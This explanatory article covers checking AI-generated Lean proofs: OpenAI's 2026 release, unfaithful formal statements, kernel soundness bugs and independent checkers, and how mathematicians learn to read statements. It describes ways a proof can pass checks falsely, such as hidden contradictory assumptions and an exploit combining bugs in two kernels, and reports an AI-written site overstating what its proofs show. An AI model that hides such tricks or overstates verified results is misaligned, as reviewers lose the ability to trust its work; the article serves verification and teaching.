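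The remaining work in Buzzard's project is mostly on definitions and explanation, which is harder for a beginner than proving a small lemma from a blueprint. The agents proved about 2,700 such lemmas a day on average. As recently as the Equational Theories Project, contributors found that publicly available language models were of little use for writing proofs and that older automatic provers did much better. Projects no longer need students to prove lemmas, though students can still learn from doing so.

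Fast automation can also remove the reason to think about a problem. For one of their laws, Bolan and colleagues developed a sophisticated theory that finite counterexamples later made unnecessary. They write that they would not have found the theory if they had found the counterexamples first. A project meant to train students might therefore have to reserve some lemmas for them, much as the Zurich teachers switched off Copilot. It might also have to ask them to write part of the blueprint.

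## OpenAI's 2026 theorem release: what a passing check certifies

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on open problems, many with Lean code. Anthropic's agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem a month earlier, but mathematicians already believed that theorem and could read its statement in one line. Often neither was true of the theorems in OpenAI's release. In November, Buzzard wrote a post for Xena about what people should check before concluding that such a theorem is correct.

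### What OpenAI released

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

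Published counts of the formalized results differ. On 8 October, a French news site reported that 162 of the 722 manuscripts had been checked in Lean (Actu Alt Plus, *OpenAI et les maths*, 2026). Two days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. That would be 303 if the share is of the 722 papers, or 156, close to the French count, if it is of the 372 problems. In November, Buzzard wrote that around 45% of the papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code, but also that 290 theorems did. The most likely explanation is that some of the 290 theorems belong to more than one paper, since the release has nearly two papers per problem. OpenAI had promised to add formalizations as it obtained them, so the totals probably grew after October. Buzzard also counted incomplete code.

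OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Lean reliably catches this kind of mistake, just as it caught the student's use of k for two different witnesses. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs within days, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Mistakes can spread because the papers build on one another. For example, the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide which equations have fractional solutions, depends on two other papers in the release.

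So the Lean code is valuable, but how valuable depends on the answers to four questions, which Buzzard recommends asking about any Lean repository and especially an AI-generated one:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated, without extra axioms?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, or do independent checkers accept it as well?

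By mid-November, nobody had worked through these questions systematically for OpenAI's papers. Buzzard had no reason to expect any of the tests to fail, and pointed out that anyone could run them.

### Lean code that proves a different theorem

For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete and included whatever it had.

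One example is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. A local ring describes a space near a point algebraically, and its multiplicity is a whole number that measures how complicated the space is there. The conjecture is that multiplicity cannot go down when we extend a local ring to a larger ring in a well-behaved way. OpenAI's paper has a proof for every dimension and characteristic. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of that paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result.

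Someone who checks only whether the code passes would miss this difference. The corollary is in a file written for comparator, which can confirm that the code proves the statement in that file but doesn't compare the file with the paper. A reader has to do that. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

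This can also happen with complete code. In December 2026, the website Go Check Yourself examined a repository that proposes a proof of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (2026) reports that the Lean code compiles, has no `sorry` and uses only standard axioms. The theorems establish that a method for solving logic puzzles by combining clues, up to four pieces at a time, is fast and never gives a wrong answer. But they guarantee an answer only if the limit of four can be raised as far as the puzzle needs, and then the method may not be fast. When the auditors ran the program on 16-variable puzzles with no solution, it returned "undecided". All the theorems are correct, but P = NP doesn't follow from them.

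### Three unfaithful statements

A faithful statement is a formal statement that says what the informal theorem was meant to say. Unfaithful ones can look quite harmless. Buzzard gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean, however, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, reproduces the version that Anthropic's agents proved, which adds the assumptions `0 < a`, `0 < b` and `0 < c`.

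Lean accepts the false version as a statement, because false statements are still meaningful. But it will reject every attempted proof, so the author will probably discover the mistake. A misstatement is more dangerous if it makes a theorem too easy to prove.

Contradictory assumptions do this. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and suppose an assumption from an earlier draft is still in the statement:

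```
import Mathlib

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) (heven : Even n)
    (hsmall : n < 2) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

No number is both greater than 2 and less than 2. Anything follows from a contradiction, so `exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`. Then `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, derives `False` from `hn` and `hsmall`. The proof doesn't involve primes, and it would work for any other conclusion, even n = n + 1.

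The contradiction is easy to see here because the two assumptions are next to each other. But Lean also lets authors declare variables and assumptions once, near the top of a file, and include them in later theorems. On the forum where Amarathunge asked for a hint, Jason Rute warned in December 2025 that an AI system could make a proof look believable by putting inconsistent variables before the theorem, though he said such tricks had been rare so far.

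Readers can test for this by looking for one example that satisfies every assumption. The number 4 is even and greater than 2, but it isn't less than 2, and no other number greater than 2 is either. The proof also never uses `heven`, the assumption that n is even, though you would expect a proof of Goldbach's conjecture to need it. A linter like the one that found unused arguments in the Liquid Tensor Experiment would probably flag the unused assumption.

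Some misstatements turn on a convention. Division by zero is undefined on paper, but Mathlib defines x/0 as 0 for real numbers, so that division always has a result. This usually does no harm, because the theorems that need a nonzero denominator include that as an assumption. For instance, the theorem that x/x = 1 requires x ≠ 0. It can still change the meaning of a new statement:

```
import Mathlib

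theorem has_solution : ∃ x : ℝ, (x ^ 2 + 1) / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

In ordinary mathematics, the equation has no solution, because a fraction is zero only if its numerator is, and x² + 1 is always at least 1. In Lean, x = 0 is a solution because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. To make the statement faithful, the author has to add that x is not 0, which makes the theorem false and therefore unprovable. Lean also defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers.

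If a theorist defines the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B, Lean's convention that dividing by zero gives 0 affects the result. When B has probability 0, the probabilities of A and "not A" given B are both 0, so they add up to 0 instead of 1. A theorem about how an agent reasons in situations it considers impossible could depend on this without the author intending it.

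The Goldbach and division theorems would pass Buzzard's other three tests. They compile, they need no extra axioms, and an independent checker would accept them.

### Statements that take thousands of lines

These examples are a few lines long, and a mathematician who knows Lean can find the mistakes quickly. Important results sometimes have short statements too. In one 199-page OpenAI paper, the model proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which makes it hard to rig.

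Other statements need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. One is the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A formal statement of it, proposed in November 2026 for Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code. A mistake in any definition the statement uses could change its meaning.

The AI company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Axiom's statement of the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those lines carefully. He considers the proof itself by far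 the best evidence that the statement is right.

It is reasonable to treat the proof as some evidence that the definitions are correct, though this sounds circular. Suppose the library had defined the wrong group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But if one of the definitions were so broad that it covered all finite simple groups, the theorem would be trivial and its proof would not be evidence that the definitions are correct. Definitions that include too much are therefore the main concern when checking those 5,600 lines for mistakes. A statement without a proof, like the one for the Hodge conjecture, lacks even this support.

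Readers can ignore most of the remaining code if they only want to know whether the main theorem is true. Asher used pairs of AI agents to compare Anthropic's intermediate results on Fermat's Last Theorem with the papers they came from. Some of the Lean versions were narrower than the originals, and others used different definitions. None of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error, and the differences don't affect the final theorem. But a mathematician who wants to use an intermediate result elsewhere has to read its formal statement first, because it may be weaker than the published one.

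### How often formal statements are wrong

AI systems now write formal statements faster than people can read them. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Thomas Hales (2026) considers autoformalization, the translation of informal mathematics into formal language by an AI system, practical in 2026. His own formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 work-years. In May, a group at Meta translated a large part of 26 textbooks, and in September another project announced that it would translate all known mathematics.

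*Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best current method scored 71.4% for accuracy when translating the statements of theorems, even though people had already formalized all the definitions it needed. No method had attempted to translate the definitions as well. The remaining 28.6% may include translations that Lean rejects, which do less damage than those that compile but mean something else. OpenAI's model may well do better, but even if it mistranslated only one statement in twenty, about 14 of the 290 theorems would be affected.

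People make these mistakes too. Min and colleagues cite two collections of formal statements that people wrote to test AI systems. In ProofNet, researchers found and corrected mistakes in 118 of 371 problems, or 31.8%. In PutnamBench, which uses problems from an American university competition, they have found at least 58 mistakes in 672 Lean statements, or 8.6%. Experts translated this fairly elementary mathematics for publication, so a newcomer who formalizes an original idea should expect to get some statements wrong.

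Software can't yet find such mistakes reliably. One common method is to have an AI system translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. This can help, but it comes with no guarantee. If there is already a correct formal version, a program can compare the two formal statements, but it has to decide which differences matter:

- If it requires identical text, it will reject "no n fails to have property P" as a version of "every n has property P".
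- If it also unfolds definitions, it still can't match m + 0 with 0 + m, for the same reason that `rfl` alone can't prove 0 + n = n in the Natural Number Game.
- If it accepts any two statements that Lean can prove equivalent, it accepts far too much. Any two true statements are equivalent in this sense, so 1 + 1 = 2 would count as a version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

As a compromise, a program named BEq+ allows only a few simple tactics in the proof of equivalence. Of the pairs it marked as equivalent, 98% were, but it recognised only 48.3% of all equivalent pairs. It can also wrongly match two different statements when both are very easy to prove, such as n × 1 = n and n + 0 = n. None of this helps with a new theorem, because nobody has a correct formal version to compare against.

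The remaining option is careful reading, by people or by AI systems. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small attempt at this. The site, which is written by an AI model, refers to 26 Lean files as machine-checked proofs. After Buzzard's post, AI agents compared every sentence about those files with the formal statements. Most sentences matched, but thirteen claimed more than the files prove and needed correcting. The agents listed another twenty for later attention. In most of those twenty, the file proves something exact about its own definition, while the page discusses the real thing the definition stands for. Theorists who define "agent" in Lean and then write about agents can easily make the same mistake.

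### Compiling the code and checking its axioms

Buzzard had to borrow a machine just to check whether the code for Fermat's Last Theorem compiled. Compiling also carries some risk, because Lean tactics are programs and can do anything a program can do, including deleting files. Buzzard therefore ran Anthropic's code in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The Lean Language Reference warns that code from a determined attacker could take over the machine and make any later check meaningless.

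The result of a check can also change over time. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files stopped compiling under newer releases of Lean, although nobody had edited them. The mathematics was still fine, and both files compiled again after small repairs that didn't change the statements. Only one of the site's instructions for checking its proofs named the release to use. A repository of hundreds of proofs needs someone to maintain it, or at least a record of the exact Lean version under which everything compiled.

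Code that compiles may still not prove the stated theorem, because it could contain a `sorry` or a false axiom. Comparator can rule out both, because its user also lists the permitted axioms, according to the documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index. The documentation's example permits three, which are Lean's standard ones:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when we group objects together by some relation, related objects end up in the same group.
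- `Classical.choice`: from any collection that isn't empty, we can choose an element.

Most mathematicians readily accept all three axioms. An author might reasonably want to add another for a known result that is too hard to formalize. Rute would allow this in some cases but thinks each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Readers would also have to check that the axiom exactly matches the published result, which brings back the problem of faithful statements.

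Some authors promise to use even fewer axioms. Artificial Wasteland had stated on many pages that its proofs do not need `Classical.choice`, but under Lean 4.36.0, eight of its theorems started to list it. Lean had switched from one library proof of a routine fact about equality to another. The theorems meant the same as before and were still correct, but the claim about their axioms had become false. This would hardly matter to most readers, who accept the axiom anyway.

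### Kernel bugs and independent checkers

Everything so far assumes that the kernel is correct. In July 2026, people found two bugs that could make it accept a proof of `False`, and therefore of any theorem. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit that bug, an attacker's program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already do damage in simpler ways. Comparator was not affected, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

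Ramana Kumar found the other, which was more serious because it worked even against comparator. Lean's developers released a fix on 28 July, described in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Roughly, when certain definitions had an ingredient that their own parts never mentioned, the kernel dropped the ingredient without checking it, so an attacker could hide something invalid there and derive a contradiction. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in an August account quoted in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Someone writing Lean normally could not have triggered it by accident, because the part of Lean that processes user code does check the ingredient. An attacker had to bypass that part and send the definition directly to the kernel.

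The usual protection against a faulty kernel is to run the proof through a second, independently written checker. If the two programs have different bugs, an honest mistake is very unlikely to get past both. nanoda, the main outside checker, did not have the bug Kumar had found in the kernel, but it had a different one, and Kumar wrote a proof that exploited both. A repository on the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of numbers, passed the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda this way. A second checker is much better protection against mistakes than against someone deliberately looking for weaknesses.

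Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 in a public collection. An attacker would have to find a proof that fools every checker the reader decides to run. Breitner, who works on Lean, considered the real solution to be a verified checker, one proven never to accept a false statement. Mario Carneiro had been working towards one for years. Breitner first tried a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory, but it was too slow for practical use. He then built a verified checker, con-leche. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it.

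Lean now includes a command that checks a project with the official kernel and four independently written ones, including con-leche. All five accepted Artificial Wasteland's 26 files, including those behind the thirteen overstated claims. Running more checkers doesn't help when a formal statement fails to match the informal claim, because they all check the same formal statement. Verifying a checker also depends on a formal statement, since the proof is only as good as its definition of a correct checker, which someone has to read.

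Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. For OpenAI's papers, a kernel exploit is therefore a smaller worry than a formal statement that doesn't match the paper's theorem. About 38 formalizations don't state the main theorem, and nobody has reported one that depends on a kernel bug.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he doesn't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He has a point, since few readers will compile the code. But this authority is unusually easy to challenge, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the compilation, the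 axiom check and the comparison between kernels, and will get the same answers as an expert.

The formal statement is different, because readers who can't follow the definitions have to trust somebody who can. For an ordinary paper that would be the author, but OpenAI credits these papers only to "OpenAI", so readers have no named mathematician to ask why a definition is the right one. They have to find an expert who has checked the definitions or learn to read them themselves, as some researchers on Banach lattices have begun to do.

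## Banach lattice researchers: learning to read statements when AI writes the proofs

A Banach lattice is a space whose elements have both a size and an order. In the space of continuous functions on an interval, for example, f ≤ g means that f(x) ≤ g(x) at every point. In early 2026, researchers who study such spaces began using AI systems to translate their papers into Lean. They relied on Lean's kernel to check the proofs and taught one another to read the statements.

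### How the group began

As postdocs at ETH Zürich, Mitchell Taylor and Jaume de Dios Pont guessed that AI systems would become good at coding before proving theorems. If so, an AI system might one day turn finished research into Lean code. Neither of them knew any Lean, so de Dios Pont taught a course on it in autumn 2025. The class started with the Natural Number Game, learned some theory, and then read and wrote Lean proofs.

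By Taylor's own account, Taylor was probably the worst student in the class, had little programming experience, and missed several lectures and some homework. But about ten hours of class time taught Taylor enough that, once AI systems could write the code, Taylor could confidently check that the Lean versions of research papers were right.

In February 2026, de Dios Pont suggested trying this on their joint papers, and two of the papers were in Lean within a month. More than a dozen colleagues have since verified their own papers. David Muñoz-Lahoz, who had formalized a central theorem about Banach lattices for fun in 2025, built a shared Lean library and added the core theory of the field within two months. Lukas Liehr had never used Lean before March and has since produced several million lines of it.

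The ten hours are one person's estimate, and nobody tested how accurate Taylor's checking was. Confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy, as Kahneman and Klein found. Taylor had also helped write the papers, so already knew the intended meaning of each theorem. A newcomer reading an unfamiliar theorem would have to learn the mathematics as well as the notation.

### A game with one wrong statement

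*A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, describes a game the group used for practice. They gave a language model a theorem in ordinary language and asked for two Lean versions, one with the statement imported directly from Mathlib and one with a subtle error. The players then had to identify the correct version and find the error in the other.

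One of the guide's examples of a Lean statement is the theorem that the geometric mean of two nonnegative numbers, √(ab), is never more than their ordinary average. A round of the game about this theorem might look like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem version_A (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    Real.sqrt (a * b) ≤ a + b / 2 := by
  sorry

theorem version_B (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
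    Real.sqrt (a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

Both versions take two real numbers and assume neither is negative, so the difference must be in the conclusion. Trying a = 2 and b = 8 doesn't rule out either version. The square root is 4, so version A gives 4 ≤ 6 and version B gives 4 ≤ 5, both of which are true.

Equal numbers are a better test, because their geometric mean and their average are the same. With a = b = 4, version B correctly gives 4 ≤ 4, while version A gives 4 ≤ 6. Version A is missing a pair of brackets. Lean divides before it adds, so `a + b / 2` means a plus half of b, which exceeds the average by a/2. Version A is therefore true but weaker than the theorem, and an AI system could prove it without anyone noticing the mistake.

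The game gives quick, clear feedback on a skill that Lean can't check. Because one version comes from Mathlib, players have a reliable answer to compare with. Liehr and colleagues found the game fun and effective, though they don't report measurements. The game is easier than real checking in one respect, because players know that exactly one version is wrong. In a new paper, every statement might be faithful, or several might not be, and Mathlib won't contain the answer. A harder version of the game could sometimes include two correct statements or none.

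Some errors begin in the original sentence. Suppose a paper says that if f is continuous then, for every x from 0 to 1, |f(x)| ≤ M for some number M. Lean has two ways to write the conclusion:

```
∃ M, ∀ x ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1, |f x| ≤ M
∀ x ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1, ∃ M, |f x| ≤ M
```

The top line requires a single M that works for every x, which is a real theorem about continuous functions. The bottom line allows a different M for each x, so M = |f(x)| works for any f. For example, let f(x) = 1/x for positive x and f(0) = 0. At x = 0.01 we can take M = 100, and every other point has its own M, but no single M works for all of them.

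An author who has only one of these readings in mind may not notice the other. Blanchet's (2026) tool PaperFormalizer uses AI agents to translate a paper into Lean, but pauses for the author to choose whenever a statement has more than one reading. Blanchet's reason is that only the author knows which one is right. These pauses could help a beginner in alignment theory discover an ambiguity before spending weeks on a proof.

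### Why reading takes less time to learn

Someone writing a proof in Lean has to include every detail, know which tactics to use and, if others will build on the code, plan for reuse. Reading version A or version B requires none of this, because they contain only variables, assumptions and a conclusion. For this reason, Liehr and colleagues say that learning to read Lean takes significantly less time than learning to write proofs in it. In his slides *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura even describes formal mathematics as easier to read than LaTeX, the markup mathematicians use for ordinary papers.

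University courses that teach people to write Lean take much longer. In *Lean for Mathematics* (Selinger, 2026), a term-long course at Dalhousie University, students started with the type theory behind Lean and a month later, in the tenth lecture, were still working on how Lean defines basic objects such as numbers and lists. That is sensible preparation for someone who will write proofs, but Taylor needed much less. Muñoz-Lahoz's *Autoformalize your Math*, a tutorial for mathematicians with no serious experience of computers, has one chapter on reading Lean. Other chapters explain how to use a terminal, install the software and work with a language model.

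AI systems write so much Lean that reading the proofs is impractical anyway. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports that formalizing a theorem about fluid flow with collaborators took roughly 48 hours and produced 414,000 lines. Formalizing a 145-page paper of Armstrong's own took about 36 hours.

A short statement can depend on long definitions, as Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups does. Banach lattice researchers have less of this problem because they share a library. Once people have checked its definition of a Banach lattice, a reader of the next paper has to check only what is new. An alignment theorist who invents a definition of an agent cannot rely on a definition that others have already checked, and ten hours of Lean would not be enough for them to tell whether the new definition is good.

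### By hand, with guidance, or automatically

Taylor uses Lean differently depending on how much of the work a person does. Taylor thinks people understand a theorem best when they formalize it by hand, and Filippo Nuccio, who worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, explains why in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026). Published proofs can seldom be typed straight into Lean. They may be at the wrong level of generality, bury the main idea in computation, or repeat an argument without identifying the common pattern. The person formalizing has to notice these problems and reorganize the mathematics. Nuccio suggests that the finished code is one way to certify that somebody understood the argument, but this holds only if a person did the reorganizing.

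People can also learn what their own proofs assume by formalizing them. According to de Moura's slides, Terence Tao was formalizing one of his papers when Lean could not complete a step. The step needed n − 3 to be positive, but Tao had assumed only that n was greater than 2, which allows n = 3. He added a footnote to the published paper.

Taylor uses a method he calls semi-autoformalization, in which a person guides the definitions and statements and an AI system writes the code, to explore the "large-scale geometry" of a proof or a research field, which presumably means how the main results fit together. The method resembles writing a blueprint and giving the lemmas to AI agents, so it is probably the most useful one for training alignment theorists, although nobody has tested it on students. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a lecture from a 2026 university mini-course, also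 separates translating a statement from finding its proof.

When Taylor only wants to know quickly whether a theorem is correct, the AI system does nearly everything. Taylor doesn't suggest that this teaches anyone much about the proof, but it can change how people do research. A paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations typically has five or six largely independent parts, which must fit together at the end. A mistake in one part can undo months of work. Taylor and colleagues therefore use Lean to set "checkpoints". Once Lean has confirmed the early parts, they can try a riskier idea in the next one.

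The early tools worked so badly that in February and March the group had to design its own procedures for getting usable Lean from a language model. Liehr and colleagues found this extremely instructive and think it made them better at adapting to later tools. By November, a basic set of prompts was enough for most self-contained papers under 150 pages, so someone who starts now can skip most of the work of designing procedures, but also misses what the group learned from it.

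### Brown and STOC: asking people to explain

Taylor understood the theorems before an AI system formalized them, but a student who hands in an AI-written proof may not understand the theorem it proves, and Lean will accept the proof either way. Limiting which tactics students can use, as teachers at Orsay and Johns Hopkins did, no longer helps if students can have an AI system do the whole exercise.

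Instructors at Brown University let the AI system write the proof and assess students on something else. In the assignment *Return to Moravia* (Brown University, 2026), students return to their earlier program for Kruskal's algorithm, which connects all the points in a network using links with the smallest total weight. They have Claude translate the program into Lean closely enough that they can recognise their own code.

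Lean then requires a proof that the program always stops. Part of the program searches the network, keeping one list of points to visit and another of points already seen. When it visits a new point, it adds the point's neighbours to the first list and the point itself to the second, so both lists can grow. The instructors suggest deleting a point's connections when the search visits it. Then every step shortens the list of points to visit or shrinks the network, so the search has to end. They ask students to think about why the deletion is safe. It is safe because the point's neighbours are already on the list of points to visit by then.

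Next, Claude writes three theorems about the program's output: it is a tree (it has no loops), it connects every point, and its total weight is as small as possible. The students have to read these statements and confirm that they mean what they should. Then Claude proves them. The instructors tell the students that they probably won't understand any of the proof, and that this is fine.

Suppose three points are connected in a triangle, and the connections have weights 1, 2 and 3. The algorithm picks the connections with weights 1 and 2, for a total of 3. A program that returned all three would connect every point but form a loop. A program that returned those with weights 2 and 3 would produce a tree connecting every point, but its total weight would be 5. So a student who lets Claude omit or weaken one theorem may end up certifying an incorrect program.

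Claude will probably also add assumptions to make the proofs work, and the student has to judge these. It is reasonable to assume the network is in one piece, because otherwise no tree can connect all the points. Assuming that no two connections cost the same would be more suspicious, since the program should handle ties.

Students submit a written explanation of the three statements in their own words. They may ask Claude what the Lean code means, but must not use AI for any of the writing. This assesses the part that Lean can't check, although a student could still paraphrase Claude's explanation without understanding it. A round of the Banach lattice group's game, played in class with the student's own theorems, would be harder to fake. The teacher could change "no more expensive than any other tree that connects every point" to "no more expensive than the whole network", and ask which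 bad answers the theorem now allows. In the triangle, picking 2 and 3 would pass, because their total of 5 is less than the whole network's 6.

Professional researchers can also submit work they don't understand. *Explaining the New Policies* gives the organisers' reasons for changing the 2027 rules of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. AI tools make it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers worry that such authors would give talks and be unable to answer basic questions. They also expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list has 1,665, despite a limit of five per author.

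Authors therefore have to submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining their results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to prepare the slides with AI, but require a human author to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. STOC's call for papers nevertheless describes the written paper as the primary object of review.

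The organisers call these rules experiments. One weakness of the video is that authors can rehearse an explanation written by an AI system, and nobody can interrupt with a question. A mentor who meets a student in person can ask what goes wrong if an assumption is removed from the theorem. A student who understands the theorem about bounded functions should be able to suggest a counterexample like 1/x.

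### Is understanding the goal?

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Scholze, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that the primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding, and that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for it. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and put in textbooks. AI systems can now produce the solution without the rest of this process. The medallists add that they often give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills, which students don't develop if an AI system solves the problems for them.

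Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. Expertise is selective, so verified machine proofs give people more to build on and force them to decide what is worth understanding. Taylor's checkpoints are a good example of this freedom. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues also think that a large formalization effort could greatly expand exploration if done well, but they expect a rushed one to do lasting damage.

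Nguyen's argument is convincing for researchers like Taylor, who can already judge which results to rely on and which to study. It is much weaker for students, because they have not yet developed that judgement, and the medallists give them problems partly to help them develop it.

Students also respond to what their field rewards. In the other reply that Proofs and Prompts published, the postdoc Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but notes that mathematical institutions have always rewarded papers and so can hardly blame machines for producing results efficiently. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have traditionally received it for proving open problems. A training programme for alignment theorists could do this on a small scale by grading students' explanations as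 well as their theorems.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, objects to making understanding the right priority for everyone. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. But Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve, and gives an example from childhood. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started by looking at the differences between successive cubes:

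| | |
| --- | --- |
| Cubes | 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 1, 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 6, 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6, 6 |

Gowers eventually noticed that the same thing happens with any power n, and that the last row always repeats n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This did not lead to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Gowers had no proof that a proof assistant could have accepted. But when the topic came up in lessons years later, Gowers understood it much better for having discovered it alone.

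## The natural latents theorem: an error found by hand, then a proof in Lean

On 11 August 2026, the alignment theorist David Lorell published a Lean proof that AI systems had helped write and that Lorell had not studied closely. The theorem is about natural latents, which Lorell and John Wentworth use to ask when two minds must share a concept. A year earlier, the two had published a proof they wrote by hand. It was wrong, and two other researchers found the mistake while working through it for practice.

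### What a natural latent is

A latent variable is one that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what people do observe. Suppose a fair coin decides between "odd" and "even", and two people, who both see the coin, each pick a number of that kind at random from 1 to 6. Call the numbers X₁ and X₂, and call their parity Λ. The parity has two useful properties:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
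- Redundancy: we can recover Λ from X₁ alone, or from X₂ alone.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call a variable with both properties a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give us no more information about a distant one.

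Few real variables satisfy these conditions exactly, so the theory measures how far they fall short, in bits. The entropy H(Λ) is our uncertainty about Λ, which is 1 bit for a fair coin, and H(Λ|X₁) is the uncertainty that remains after we learn X₁. The mutual information I(X₁;X₂|Λ) is how much X₁ tells us about X₂, on average, if we already know Λ. A deterministic natural latent with error ε satisfies

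I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε, H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε.

A stochastic natural latent satisfies the same mediation condition but a weaker form of redundancy:

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε, I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε.

The weaker form requires only that someone who knows one number learns almost nothing more about Λ from the other, so neither number has to reveal Λ. For example, let Λ′ consist of the parity together with the result of an unrelated coin toss. Λ′ still mediates, and learning X₁ after X₂ adds nothing to what we know about Λ′, so Λ′ is a stochastic natural latent with error 0. But Λ′ is not a deterministic natural latent, because neither number contains any information about the coin and H(Λ′|X₁) is therefore 1 bit.

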